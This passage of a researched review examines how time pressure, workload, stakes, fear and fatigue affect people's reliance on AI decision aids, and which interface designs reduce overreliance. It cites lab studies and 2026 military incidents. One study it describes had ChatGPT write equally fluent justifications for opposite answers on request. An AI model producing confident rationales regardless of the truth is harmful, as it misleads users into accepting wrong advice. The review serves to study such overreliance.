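Shaw and Nave scored a question as wrong if time ran out. If they also counted it as a failure to follow the chatbot, the 30-second figures for following advice are too low. Unanswered questions could explain the whole drop in following right advice if they made up 16% of the timed questions on which people opened the chat. In that case, when people did answer, they would have followed wrong advice about 86% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit. The published figures show no increase in following wrong advice under time pressure, but they don't rule out an increase among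 people who answered in time.

Shaw and Nave also conclude that an accurate chatbot can protect people from the effects of time pressure, because when the chatbot was right, the time limit lowered accuracy by 8.7 percentage points among frequent users and by 17.5 points among people who used it once or never. But participants chose how often to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways. When Shaw and Nave pooled all participants from the three experiments, the limit lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on questions without the chatbot and on questions where it gave the right answer. On average, then, access to an accurate chatbot gave no visible protection, perhaps because many people did not open it or ran out of time.

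Under the time limit, copying the chatbot more often would have helped participants. Someone who copied every answer would have been right about half the time, whereas participants with the chatbot available were right on 38.9% of questions and those working alone on 32.6%. Without a time limit, copying every answer would have given slightly worse results than participants achieved. They could not have known this, because nobody told them how accurate the chatbot was.

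The third experiment removed the time limit and tested the opposite influence. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every question whether they had been right. The others received neither payment nor feedback.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice after opening the chat | 20.0% | 42.3% |
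| Followed right advice after opening the chat | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

People who were paid and given feedback became better at telling good advice from bad. They may have tried harder, or they may have learned from the feedback that the chatbot was often wrong. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same people received both payment and feedback.

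Wrong advice still lowered accuracy by 18.7 percentage points in the group with payment and feedback, compared with 11.7 points in the group without them. The drop was larger because payment and feedback raised accuracy more on questions answered without the chatbot than on questions with wrong advice. The comparison is rough, since each person answered only one question without the chatbot.

### Why the experiments disagree

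The table below compares the main findings, including those from the 2020 experiment by Rastogi and colleagues on predicting students' results. Arrows point from less time pressure to more.

| Task | Sample | Time limit | Aid's accuracy | Wrong advice followed | Accuracy with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 28 pathology professionals | None or 10 seconds | Highly accurate on about half of images | Negative consultations 7% → 7% of estimates | Average error 11.7 → 12.2 points |
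| Luggage, advice first | Laboratory participants | 9 or 4.5 seconds | High or lower | Reportedly less reliance | Fell |
| Luggage, advice after inspection | Laboratory participants | 9 or 4.5 seconds | High or lower | Reportedly less reliance | Did not fall |
| Students' results, advice first | 47 online workers | 25 to 10 seconds | 58% | 33% → 52% of reversed predictions | Probably fell slightly |
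| Aliens, advice first, alternating blocks | Part of a sample of 159 | None or 60 seconds suggested | 70% | 51% → 56%, not significant | 74% → 72% |
| Aliens, advice first, separate groups | Part of a sample of 316 | None or 60 seconds suggested | 70% | 41% → 59% | 77% → 74% |
| Aliens, judgement first, separate groups | Part of a sample of 316 | None or 60 seconds suggested | 70% | 36% → 44%, marginal | 79% → 76% |
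| Reasoning questions, optional chatbot | 485 people, online and in a laboratory | None or 30 seconds | About 50% | 75% → 72% after opening the chat | 52% → 39% |

The percentages for wrong advice are not directly comparable. The 7% for pathologists is a share of all their estimates, and counts only cases in which their first estimate was right. The figures from the alien task are shares of the AI's bad recommendations, and include people who would have chosen the same medicine without the AI. The chatbot figures leave out everyone who did not ask for advice.

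Some of the disagreement probably comes from how much time the aid saved. In the alien experiment, participants could read a recommendation in seconds or spend more than a minute working through the rules, so following the AI clearly helped them meet the deadline. Following the AI also saved time when participants had ten facts to consider about each student. In the experiment with reasoning questions, participants who wanted advice had to type a question to the chatbot and read its reply while a 30-second clock ran, and time pressure slightly reduced how often they asked. A doctor with a risk score already on her screen is more like the participants in the alien experiment, while one who has to open a chatbot and describe the patient is more like those answering the reasoning questions.

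The tasks also differed in how much extra time could improve a person's own answer. Someone who works through all the rules for an alien can find the best medicine with certainty, so a deadline removes a very effective way to check the AI's advice. A pathologist who looks at an image for longer may get a slightly better impression, but she still can't be sure without counting the cells. Her ability to catch a wrong figure may therefore depend less on how much time she has.

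Differences in expertise could matter too, but the experiments can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the task, because the professionals all judged tumour cells and the members of the public all did other tasks. To separate them, researchers would have to give experts and beginners the same cases, advice and deadline. They would also need to include people who judge every case twice without the aid, and to report unanswered cases separately from rejected advice.

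## Experiments on threat, workload, high stakes and lost sleep

A countdown clock mainly limits a person's time, but a doctor in an emergency may also have several patients to watch, fear for one of their lives, or have been awake all night. These conditions may affect her use of an aid differently. The rule for when to check implies that she should check less under a heavier workload, because each check takes time she needs for other tasks, and more when the stakes are higher, because an error would do more harm. Tiredness makes checking harder and perhaps less likely to reveal a mistake. Fear might make her stop looking early, as it did with Keinan's students.

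### Several tasks and interruptions

According to Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, the prevailing view was that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. They cite a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, who found that people monitored automation poorly, a pattern known as complacency, when they had other work to do.

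Lyell and colleagues tested whether people with only one task would also rely too much on an aid. They asked 120 Australian medical students to prescribe a list of medicines for each of nine fictional patients on a simulated hospital system. Every list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software warned about it. For three others, it missed the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. For the remaining three, it gave no warnings, and the students knew this. They could open a drug reference at any time, and the researchers told them always to check the alerts against it.

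The cases also varied in difficulty. A simple case had six pieces of information, including three medicines, and a complex case had 17, including eight medicines. In some simple cases, the system interrupted the student once with a dose calculation.

| | Simple | Simple, interrupted | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the dangerous medicine, no warnings | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed the dangerous medicine, correct warnings | 8% | 8% | 9% |
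| Missed the dangerous medicine, wrong warnings | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Withheld a safe medicine, no warnings | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Withheld a safe medicine, wrong warnings | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Students with a single, simple task made many more omission errors when the software missed the danger, and they followed most of its false alarms, so overreliance does not require a heavy workload. Interruptions and complexity did not significantly increase either kind of error when the warnings were wrong.

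This is much weaker evidence that workload makes no difference. Without warnings, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often in complex cases as in simple ones, so the extra information may not have made the task much harder. Students were interrupted only once per case, and the half-finished order stayed on the screen, so they could see where they had left off. Lyell and colleagues accept that more demanding competing tasks might have had an effect. They also cite a 2007 study by Bailey and Scerbo, in which people monitored a system less well when the task was more complex.

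The interruptions appeared only while a student was viewing drug information, so the number of students interrupted is a minimum for how many opened it. At least 116 of the 120 students opened it when the warnings were wrong, compared with at least 84 when there were no warnings. The wrong warnings seem to have prompted more students to look something up, yet most of those students still withheld the safe medicine. They may have looked up a different medicine, or read the right entry without seeing that it contradicted the warning. If workload increased errors in a busier setting, it could do so by making people read the evidence badly, even if they opened it as often as before.

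### Money at stake

Experimenters usually raise the stakes by paying participants for right answers or charging them for wrong ones. Haduong and Smith (2024) did both in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, and compared the effect with that of a time limit.

The 302 participants, all American online workers, read hotel reviews and decided whether each was genuine or fake. They answered, saw the AI's answer, and answered again. Each person judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three payment rules. Under the basic rule, a right answer earned 50 cents. Under the second, a wrong answer also cost 80 cents. Under the third, a right answer earned 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds. The AI was right on half of the reviews, but the researchers did not tell participants this.

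One group saw only the AI's answer. A second group also saw the review with the words that had influenced the answer highlighted. A third group saw a short written explanation from ChatGPT. The researchers had given ChatGPT the answer and asked for a reason, so it could produce an equally fluent case for "genuine" or "fake".

Haduong and Smith measured how often people who were wrong switched to the AI's right answer, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. A higher score is better on both measures. The table shows how each changed compared with the basic rule.

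| Explanation | Measure | Penalty for wrong answers | 30-second limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Switched to right advice | Little change | Little change |
| None | Rejected wrong advice | Fell 6% | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Switched to right advice | Rose | Fell |
| Highlighted words | Rejected wrong advice | No change | Fell |
| ChatGPT text | Switched to right advice | Fell 5% | Fell (p = 0.028) |
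| ChatGPT text | Rejected wrong advice | Fell 8% (p = 0.016) | Fell (p = 0.009) |

The p-values are corrected for multiple comparisons, and Haduong and Smith report no other significant effects of the payment rules on these two measures.

The researchers had expected the penalty to improve people's use of advice. People did take more care, spending 40% longer on the first answer and 10% longer on the second, a slowdown like the one in *Raising the Stakes*. But their accuracy hardly changed. Extra effort had little chance of revealing a mistake, because people can barely do the task. In earlier research they were right on about 55% of such reviews, when guessing would give 50%.

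With the ChatGPT explanations, people under the time limit accepted fewer of the AI's right answers and more of its wrong ones. Haduong and Smith think the time limit made people rely more on the AI, and one participant wrote that in the timed cases they "just went with it". But if people had only relied on the AI more, they would have accepted more of its right answers too. The time limit therefore seems to have made them worse at choosing which advice to follow, which is the discrimination loss that Guo and colleagues describe.

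It isn't clear how much the kind of explanation mattered. In each condition the AI was right on four reviews, and a person's first answer was wrong on about half of those, so each person's score for switching is based on roughly two reviews. The statistical models also estimate overall effects of pressure and explanations, but don't test whether the effect of pressure depends on the kind of explanation. A significant drop in the ChatGPT group and a non-significant one in another group do not show that the two groups differed. The paper's accuracy figures don't make this clearer, because its table repeats the same numbers for all three groups, while according to the text the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate.

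Losing 80 cents is also very different from being responsible for a patient. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study by Gazit and colleagues, who surveyed managers and found that the pressure of responsibility led to poorer use of AI advice. Those managers had real responsibilities, but the researchers asked them how they would behave rather than observing their decisions.

### Smoke, alarms and simulated missiles

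In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) first had each participant interact with a robot in an ordinary task and see how it behaved. They then simulated an emergency with artificial smoke and fire alarms, and the participant had to choose whether to follow the robot's instructions. People followed it even when it had already made mistakes. According to Computerworld (2016), participants in other experiments without the emergency did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

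This contrast fits the claim that threat makes people more willing to follow a machine, but it comes from separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The smoke and alarms could also have led even calm people to follow the robot. They made a quick exit more valuable and may have made the robot seem more useful, since people could reasonably suppose it was there for emergencies. Some participants may also have suspected a drill and played along.

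*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used imagined danger to other people. Before starting, participants saw a reminder that mistakes could kill children. They then viewed eight pictures in turn, for about two-thirds of a second each, with a symbol on each picture marking it as a place with enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard whether a robot agreed, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

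The robot introduced itself as fallible, but participants didn't know that it randomly agreed with them half of the time and disagreed the other half. They didn't find out during the 12 rounds whether their answers were right.

| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 72% | 65% |
| Final answer right when the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
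| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1% | 2% |
| Went against their first answer on whether to fire when the robot disagreed | 62% | 67% |

A robot in the room had no more influence on people than a robot on a screen. In the online experiment, people changed their minds in 65% of disagreements even with a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and point out that people could have inferred that a robot which disagreed half of the time was faulty. But this is hard to infer from so few rounds. If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot 90%, they should agree in about 8 of 12 rounds, and by chance they would agree in six or fewer about one time in six. Six agreements are therefore weak evidence against the robot, especially for someone who doesn't know how accurate she is. In the online experiment, people rated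 the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Given that belief, following the robot made sense, and any mistake was in believing that an unknown machine was good at the task.

The robot's random agreement also made people more confident. Among those who kept their answer after it agreed, confidence rose by 16 points out of 100 in both experiments. About a third of first answers were wrong, so some of this added confidence was in wrong answers. Among those who kept their answer after the robot disagreed, confidence fell by 8 to 9 points, but the two changes are hard to compare because these people started out more confident.

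The experiments provide limited evidence about stress because no group did the same task without the lives at stake. Participants took the task seriously and were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", but Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that it was not particularly stressful. They suggest that people under real stress may trust machines more. To test this, experimenters would need to give the same advice to frightened and calm people, and confirm with a measure such as heart rate or cortisol that the frightened group was under stress.

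The kind of decision may matter as much as the danger. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of military moral decisions, people often doubted that a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none mentioned following it blindly. One reason may be that most people have moral views of their own, while someone who only half remembers a picture has little basis for rejecting a robot's answer. But the finding relies on participants' written explanations, and few people would say they had followed a robot blindly.

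### Lost sleep

Research on sleep loss gives some reason to doubt that tired people always check a decision aid less than rested people do.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) studied operators who used aids to control a system. The researchers wanted to know how an aid's benefits and risks depend on how much of the work it does and on the operator's condition. In a 2009 paper, they had observed that tired operators looked up more information, apparently to compensate.

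This goes against the usual argument's second premise, that people with less attention and working memory check less. One explanation is that people usually know when they are tired and can guard against it, but may be less able to notice that fear has narrowed their attention.

Tired people who look up more information don't necessarily catch more errors. Suppose a rested operator checks half of an aid's wrong answers and recognises the mistake in 80% of those, so she catches 40% of the errors. When tired, she checks 70% but recognises the mistake in only half of those, so she catches 35%. She would look more careful in a log of what she opened, but she would follow more wrong advice. The extra checks also take time and effort from her other tasks. Someone who makes this effort for one night in a laboratory may not keep it up through a week of night shifts.

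*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) tested people as they stayed awake longer. Participants looked for undersea threats while software pointed out possible targets. They detected about 80% of threats throughout, even at one in the morning, when their alertness had fallen considerably. But when there was no threat, they still reported one about 80% of the time at the start and 72% later. At the start, they were about as likely to report a threat when there was none as when there was one, so there was little room for tiredness to make them worse. False alarms may have fallen because participants became more careful or because they had more practice.

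The researchers do not claim that the software protected people from fatigue. It had not improved detection when participants were alert, and nobody worked without it when very tired. Without a very tired group working unaided, the experiment could not show whether tired people performed steadily because of the aid, despite it, or because tiredness hardly affects the task.

### The military reports of September 2026

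On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* summarises CNN's account in detail. During the war with Iran that spring, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot misidentified the material, and the resulting report linked the cargo to a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, then circulated the report. Shortly before the planned boarding, officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

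CNN relied on anonymous sources. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four of them described preparations to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. The Pentagon and the Pacific branch of the command did not respond to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. An outsider therefore can't judge how easy the mistake would have been to spot.

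Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, says the incident appears to be a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but Keating also notes that CNN's report does not explain exactly how the analyst used AI. The label fits if the analyst had evidence that contradicted the chatbot and never looked at it, but not if the analyst checked the cargo list and misread it.

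The report came from a colleague in a familiar format, and the officials who prepared the boarding seem to have treated it as ordinary intelligence and learned that AI had helped to produce it only when they examined it again. A warning to be careful with AI would not have helped them, because they did not know that they were using its output. Their second check did stop the operation.

An incident like this can't show how often automation bias occurs. That requires knowing how many intelligence reports analysts write with AI, how many of those are wrong, and how many of the errors readers miss. One serious error in 100 reports would be alarming, but one in 100,000 might be better than analysts manage alone. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who studies wargames at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long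 before AI, though she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a near-clash with China than about a mistake that someone quietly corrected, and errors that no one notices go unreported.

We also cannot tell from the incident whether stress caused the error. The country was at war, but there is no information in the published accounts about whether the analyst had a deadline, felt threatened or had slept badly. Someone under little stress in peacetime could have accepted the same answer. To attribute the error to stress, we would need to compare analysts working on similar material under more and less stress. Even the USS Vincennes investigators, who had the ship's recorded data, could not fully explain the crew's mistake.

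The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a human rights body of the US House of Representatives, held its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) in Washington two days before CNN's report. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses warned human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Their concern is reasonable because a person can approve a target much faster than she can check it. But the witnesses were giving opinions, and their testimony does not measure how often officers approve wrong targets or whether speed makes this more common.

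Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) quotes Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who said in March that US forces in the Iran war were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. It also describes a letter in which more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI had helped select a girls' school in Minab as a target. The strike on the school killed at least 175 people, and Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible.

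Keating writes that outdated data probably caused that strike. If so, the error may have had little to do with stress or with trust in a machine. Even with plenty of time, an officer who checked the target against the same outdated data would have found that it matched.

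## Changing how and when advice is shown

Changing how a decision aid presents its advice can prevent only the errors that a user has some means of catching. It could not have corrected the outdated data that probably caused the Minab strike. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Both kinds can also make people reject good advice, and most remedies take time, which people under pressure don't have.

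### Judging before the advice appears

In Catalonia, a system called RisCanvi estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, and an official then confirms or changes the estimate. Officials reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures don't prove overreliance, because the 3.2% covers all prisoners and the 18% covers only those rated high-risk. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether officials would do better if they had to judge each case before seeing the estimate.

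In their first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read about three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements that pointed towards guilt or innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and in the third case its rating contradicted the statements. One group confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own verdict, while the other gave their verdict first. Everyone could answer "high", "medium" or "low".

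| Third case, in which the AI was wrong | AI first (76 people) | Judgement first (74 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Own verdict right | 37%, after seeing the rating | 66%, before seeing it |
| Right when confirming or changing the rating | 34% | 43% |
| Accepted the wrong rating | 20% | 14% |
| Changed the rating to "medium" | 46% | 43% |

The gap between 66% and 37% shows that wrong advice lowered accuracy, but not that judging first protects people, because those who scored 66% had not yet seen the advice. Once they saw it, their accuracy fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34%. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from about 7 points in favour of seeing the AI's advice first to 25 points in favour of judging first.

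At least 17 of the 49 people who had judged the third case correctly changed their answer after seeing the AI's rating. Most people who went wrong settled on "medium" rather than adopting the AI's answer. Counting only full acceptance of wrong advice would have missed most of these errors.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. Agudo and colleagues removed the ambiguous statements to test whether the AI could mislead people even when the answer was obvious, and it did. With the AI's rating on screen, 31% of the judgement-first group and 30% of the AI-first group judged all three wrongly rated cases correctly. Neither experiment had a time limit.

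According to Agudo and colleagues, Green and Chen found in 2019 that people predicted defendants' behaviour most accurately when they made an estimate, saw an algorithm's, and then estimated again. People who saw the algorithm's estimate first, or never saw it, did worse.

More recently, researchers have tested showing the advice only when it contradicts the user. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked 86 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same man. An AI model was right on 92.5% of the pairs. For some pairs, participants saw its answer beside the photographs. For others, they answered first, and if the AI's answer differed from theirs, they saw it and answered again. The table converts the published percentages into errors per 1,000 pairs.

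| Errors per 1,000 pairs | Advice shown at once | Advice shown only after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's wrong answer after seeing it | 21 | 9 |
| Gave the AI's wrong answer and never saw the advice | – | 19 |
| Rejected the AI's right answer | 56 | 40 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The difference between the totals was not statistically significant. Kokje and colleagues conclude from their three experiments that delaying advice can reduce overreliance but makes people reject more good advice. In the full count for this experiment, however, people who received delayed advice rejected fewer right answers (40 instead of 56) and more often gave the same wrong answer as the AI (28 times instead of 21).

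Those extra shared errors resemble false confirmation. When a participant made the same mistake as the AI, no advice appeared and the trial ended, whereas an AI answer on screen from the start might have prompted a closer look. The design works well for disagreements, in which participants switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong. It also adds little work, because only about 15% of pairs needed a second answer, but it doesn't protect against errors that the person and the aid share.

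Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stick with a wrong answer they are confident in. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyzes 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 people who had already answered. The surer people were of their first answer, the less often they adopted the AI's. That is sensible if their confidence reflects their accuracy, but otherwise they rely on the AI too little.

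### Cognitive forcing

Asking users for a judgement first is one form of cognitive forcing, an interface rule that makes them think before they can see or accept the advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where people use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or must name an alternative first.

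The best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), analysed the answers of 199 online workers who looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and its explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see it, give their own answer before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds.

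The table shows how well they identified the ingredient. The third row is a rough calculation from the published averages.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong advice, although they still did much worse on those meals than people without AI. It also seems to have lowered their accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was right. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so this loss cancelled most of the benefit.

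Whether forcing helps therefore depends on how often the aid is wrong. If forcing always raised accuracy by 19 points when the advice was wrong and lowered it by 5 points when the advice was right, it would improve overall accuracy only if the aid was wrong in more than about one case in five. With an aid that was wrong in one case in ten, it would lower overall accuracy by between 2 and 3 points. People might react differently to a better aid, but a remedy that improves accuracy with a poor aid may still reduce it when the aid is good.

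Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment can't show which one to use. Participants had no deadline. The 26-question session took 15 minutes on average, or about 35 seconds a question, so a 30-second wait would add a lot of time for anyone in a hurry.

The study, often cited for showing that people dislike cognitive forcing, found only a mild dislike. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. Their average trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were slightly lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. Across the designs, however, people resisted wrong advice best with the ones they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose its software by asking doctors which version they preferred might therefore pick the one that left them most likely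 to follow wrong advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. Among people high in this trait, forcing reduced the share who followed wrong advice from 77% to 57%. Among those low in it, the share fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant. But the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance, and both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The evidence for an uneven benefit is stronger for the full task, including the replacement, where accuracy when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group.

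Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The failure was clearest among people with a low need for cognition, which fits the 2021 result. But *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment on predicting diabetes in which explanations combined with guided reflection reduced overreliance and improved accuracy.

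Kokje and colleagues tested the button design on its own, with 80 people. Participants asked for the AI's answer on 27% of the face pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the answer was always visible, because they did worse on pairs the AI had right and somewhat better on pairs it had wrong. The second difference was not statistically significant. Participants were also more likely to follow advice they had asked for. People probably press the button when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to spot a wrong answer.

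### Explanations that make checking easier

A forcing rule adds effort before a person can accept the advice, while a good explanation makes the advice easier to check. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, published in 2022 and 2023, people had to find the correct exit out of four, and a simulated AI was right in 80% of the mazes. The AI's explanation was the route from the start to the exit. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the mistake by following the route.

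The way researchers displayed the same route affected whether it reduced overreliance. In hard mazes, a line drawn on the maze reduced it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did no better than no explanation, because people had to trace them step by step. In the most obvious version, the line turned blue where it had crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. The group was very small, but the result supports the idea that people reject bad advice when they can easily see that it is bad.

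In the chest-pain case, the equivalent would be to show the ECG tracing next to the "low risk" score and mark the part that the software counted as normal. A sentence stating that the ECG was normal would not help, because the doctor would still have to open the tracing to check.

Few real explanations reveal errors as clearly as a line through a wall. The language model in Haduong and Smith's 2024 experiment could argue equally fluently that a hotel review was genuine or fake. Reading such an argument takes time but does little to show whether the answer is right.

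In a master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) had people judge whether short news items were true before and after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of final answers agreed with it, with or without the highlights, though some of these people had already given the same wrong answer before seeing the prediction. The highlights did not make checking easier, because a user who learns that the word "shocking" influenced the model still doesn't know whether the story is true.

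Revealing the highlighted words one at a time seemed to reduce the number of people who moved towards wrong advice, but Yao found only limited statistical support for this. This method would also take longer than showing all the words at once.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. Wrong AI suggestions misled people whether the suggestions were bare labels or came with written reasons or highlighted text. Expertise helped somewhat. With labels alone, tutors were wrong on 66% of the questions the AI got wrong, and members of the public on 76%.

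### Showing how sure the aid is

Showing an aid's confidence can help people see which advice to check. According to Yao, a 2020 experiment by Zhang and colleagues found that confidence scores helped people tell when a model was more or less certain. But knowing when to trust the model did not automatically improve their decisions, since a person who doubts an answer still needs a way to find a better one.

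The clerk with 30 invoices and one hour has such a way, because she can check the firm's records. She has time for ten checks, and each check catches 80% of errors. The aid makes 3 errors on average, so checking ten invoices at random leaves 2.2. Suppose the aid instead marks 20 invoices as "sure", of which 1% are wrong, and 10 as "unsure", of which 28% are wrong, which is still 3 errors on average. Checking the ten unsure invoices leaves only about 0.8 errors, close to the 0.6 that would remain if she took two hours and checked every invoice.

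A confidence display could be especially useful under time pressure because it helps people spend their limited time on the cases that most need checking. This depends on the aid being less sure when it is wrong. For example, a clerk might have time to check only some of the invoices that an aid has labelled "sure" or "unsure", and so start with the "unsure" ones. If the aid were wrong equally often in both groups, the labels wouldn't help her. If it were wrong more often on the "sure" invoices, she would catch more errors by checking at random.

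Experiments have not shown gains this large. The confidence label that Rastogi and colleagues tested in 2020 barely changed overall accuracy, perhaps because their participants had no reliable records to check.

Kokje and colleagues tested a related display in 2026 with 77 people. Besides the AI's verdict, participants could see a percentage for how similar the two faces were, with anything above 60% counting as a match. When the percentage was available on request, they asked for it on 20% of the pairs the AI had wrong and 12% of those it had right, so they had some sense of when to doubt the AI. But after asking, they followed the AI less often even when it was right, and they were less accurate overall on those pairs than on pairs where they did not ask. The percentage may not have caused this, since people probably asked about the hardest pairs. It also did not settle their doubts, because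 it showed how similar the AI found the faces but not which features to compare.

### Withholding the verdict or arguing against it

An aid can reinforce confirmation bias by giving a verdict that the user already favours. Some designers therefore leave out the verdict and have the aid present evidence for and against each possibility, so that the user decides. In the chest-pain case, the screen might list the man's age and jaw pain on one side and his low troponin on the other, without the words "low risk".

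*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared an aid of this type with one that gave a recommendation. People performed equally well with both, but the recommendation made them more inclined to answer "yes". The paper uses signal detection theory, which separates people's ability to tell cases apart from how much evidence they need before saying "yes".

A doctor who sees 100 patients with heart trouble and 100 without might admit 77 of the first group and 23 of the second. If she then demanded less evidence, without getting better or worse at telling the two groups apart, she might admit 89 and 40. Her accuracy would hardly change, falling from 154 right decisions to 149, but she would miss 11 patients with heart trouble instead of 23 and admit 17 more people who did not need it. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm from each kind of mistake, and a study that measured only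 accuracy would not detect the change in which mistakes she made.

Experts were better at telling the cases apart, but the recommendation shifted their threshold too. Only people who received recommendations adjusted their threshold as the experiment went on. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* suggests that a recommendation discourages the effort that would improve people's own judgement.

Withholding the aid's verdict may do little for a person who reads only the evidence that supports her own view. A stronger measure is for the aid to present the case against that view. If a doctor writes "strained muscle", the aid would present the strongest case that it is a heart attack. Doctors already do something similar without AI when they have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

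An aid that always argues against a doctor's first diagnosis does so whether she is right or wrong, so only its reasons can help her, not the fact that it disagrees. If her first diagnosis is right in 80 of 100 cases, and the opposing argument makes her abandon 10% of her right diagnoses and correct 30% of her wrong ones, she will lose 8 right answers and gain 6. To gain more than she loses, she has to correct wrong diagnoses at more than four times the rate at which she abandons right ones. If she were right 95% of the time, she would need to do so at more than 19 times the rate. Arguing the opposite case therefore suits difficult decisions, in which people are often wrong, better than routine ones.

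People may also distrust an aid that challenges them, as participants distrusted chatbots that did so in the 2025 experiments by Rathje and colleagues. An emergency doctor would need time to read the opposing argument while her patient waited, and there seems to be little evidence on whether she would read it or click past it.

### Keeping earlier evidence in view

A display can reduce recency bias by keeping older information next to the latest. After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers built a prototype display for the officers who decide whether to fire. The display drew an aircraft's past movements instead of giving only its current altitude and speed, so an officer could see whether it had been climbing. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the aircraft's current identification,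 together with the assumptions behind that identification.

These features address both recency and confirmation bias. An officer who hears a late report that an aircraft is descending can compare it with an altitude line that has been rising for several minutes. He can also see that the aircraft's civilian signal counts against the idea that it is a fighter, even if nobody mentions the signal.

Such a display might not have been enough on the Vincennes. If Cox is right about the swapped track numbers, an officer who called up 4474 would have seen the history of the US Navy jet, which really was descending. He could have caught the mistake from that history only by noticing that the jet had never been near Bandar Abbas.

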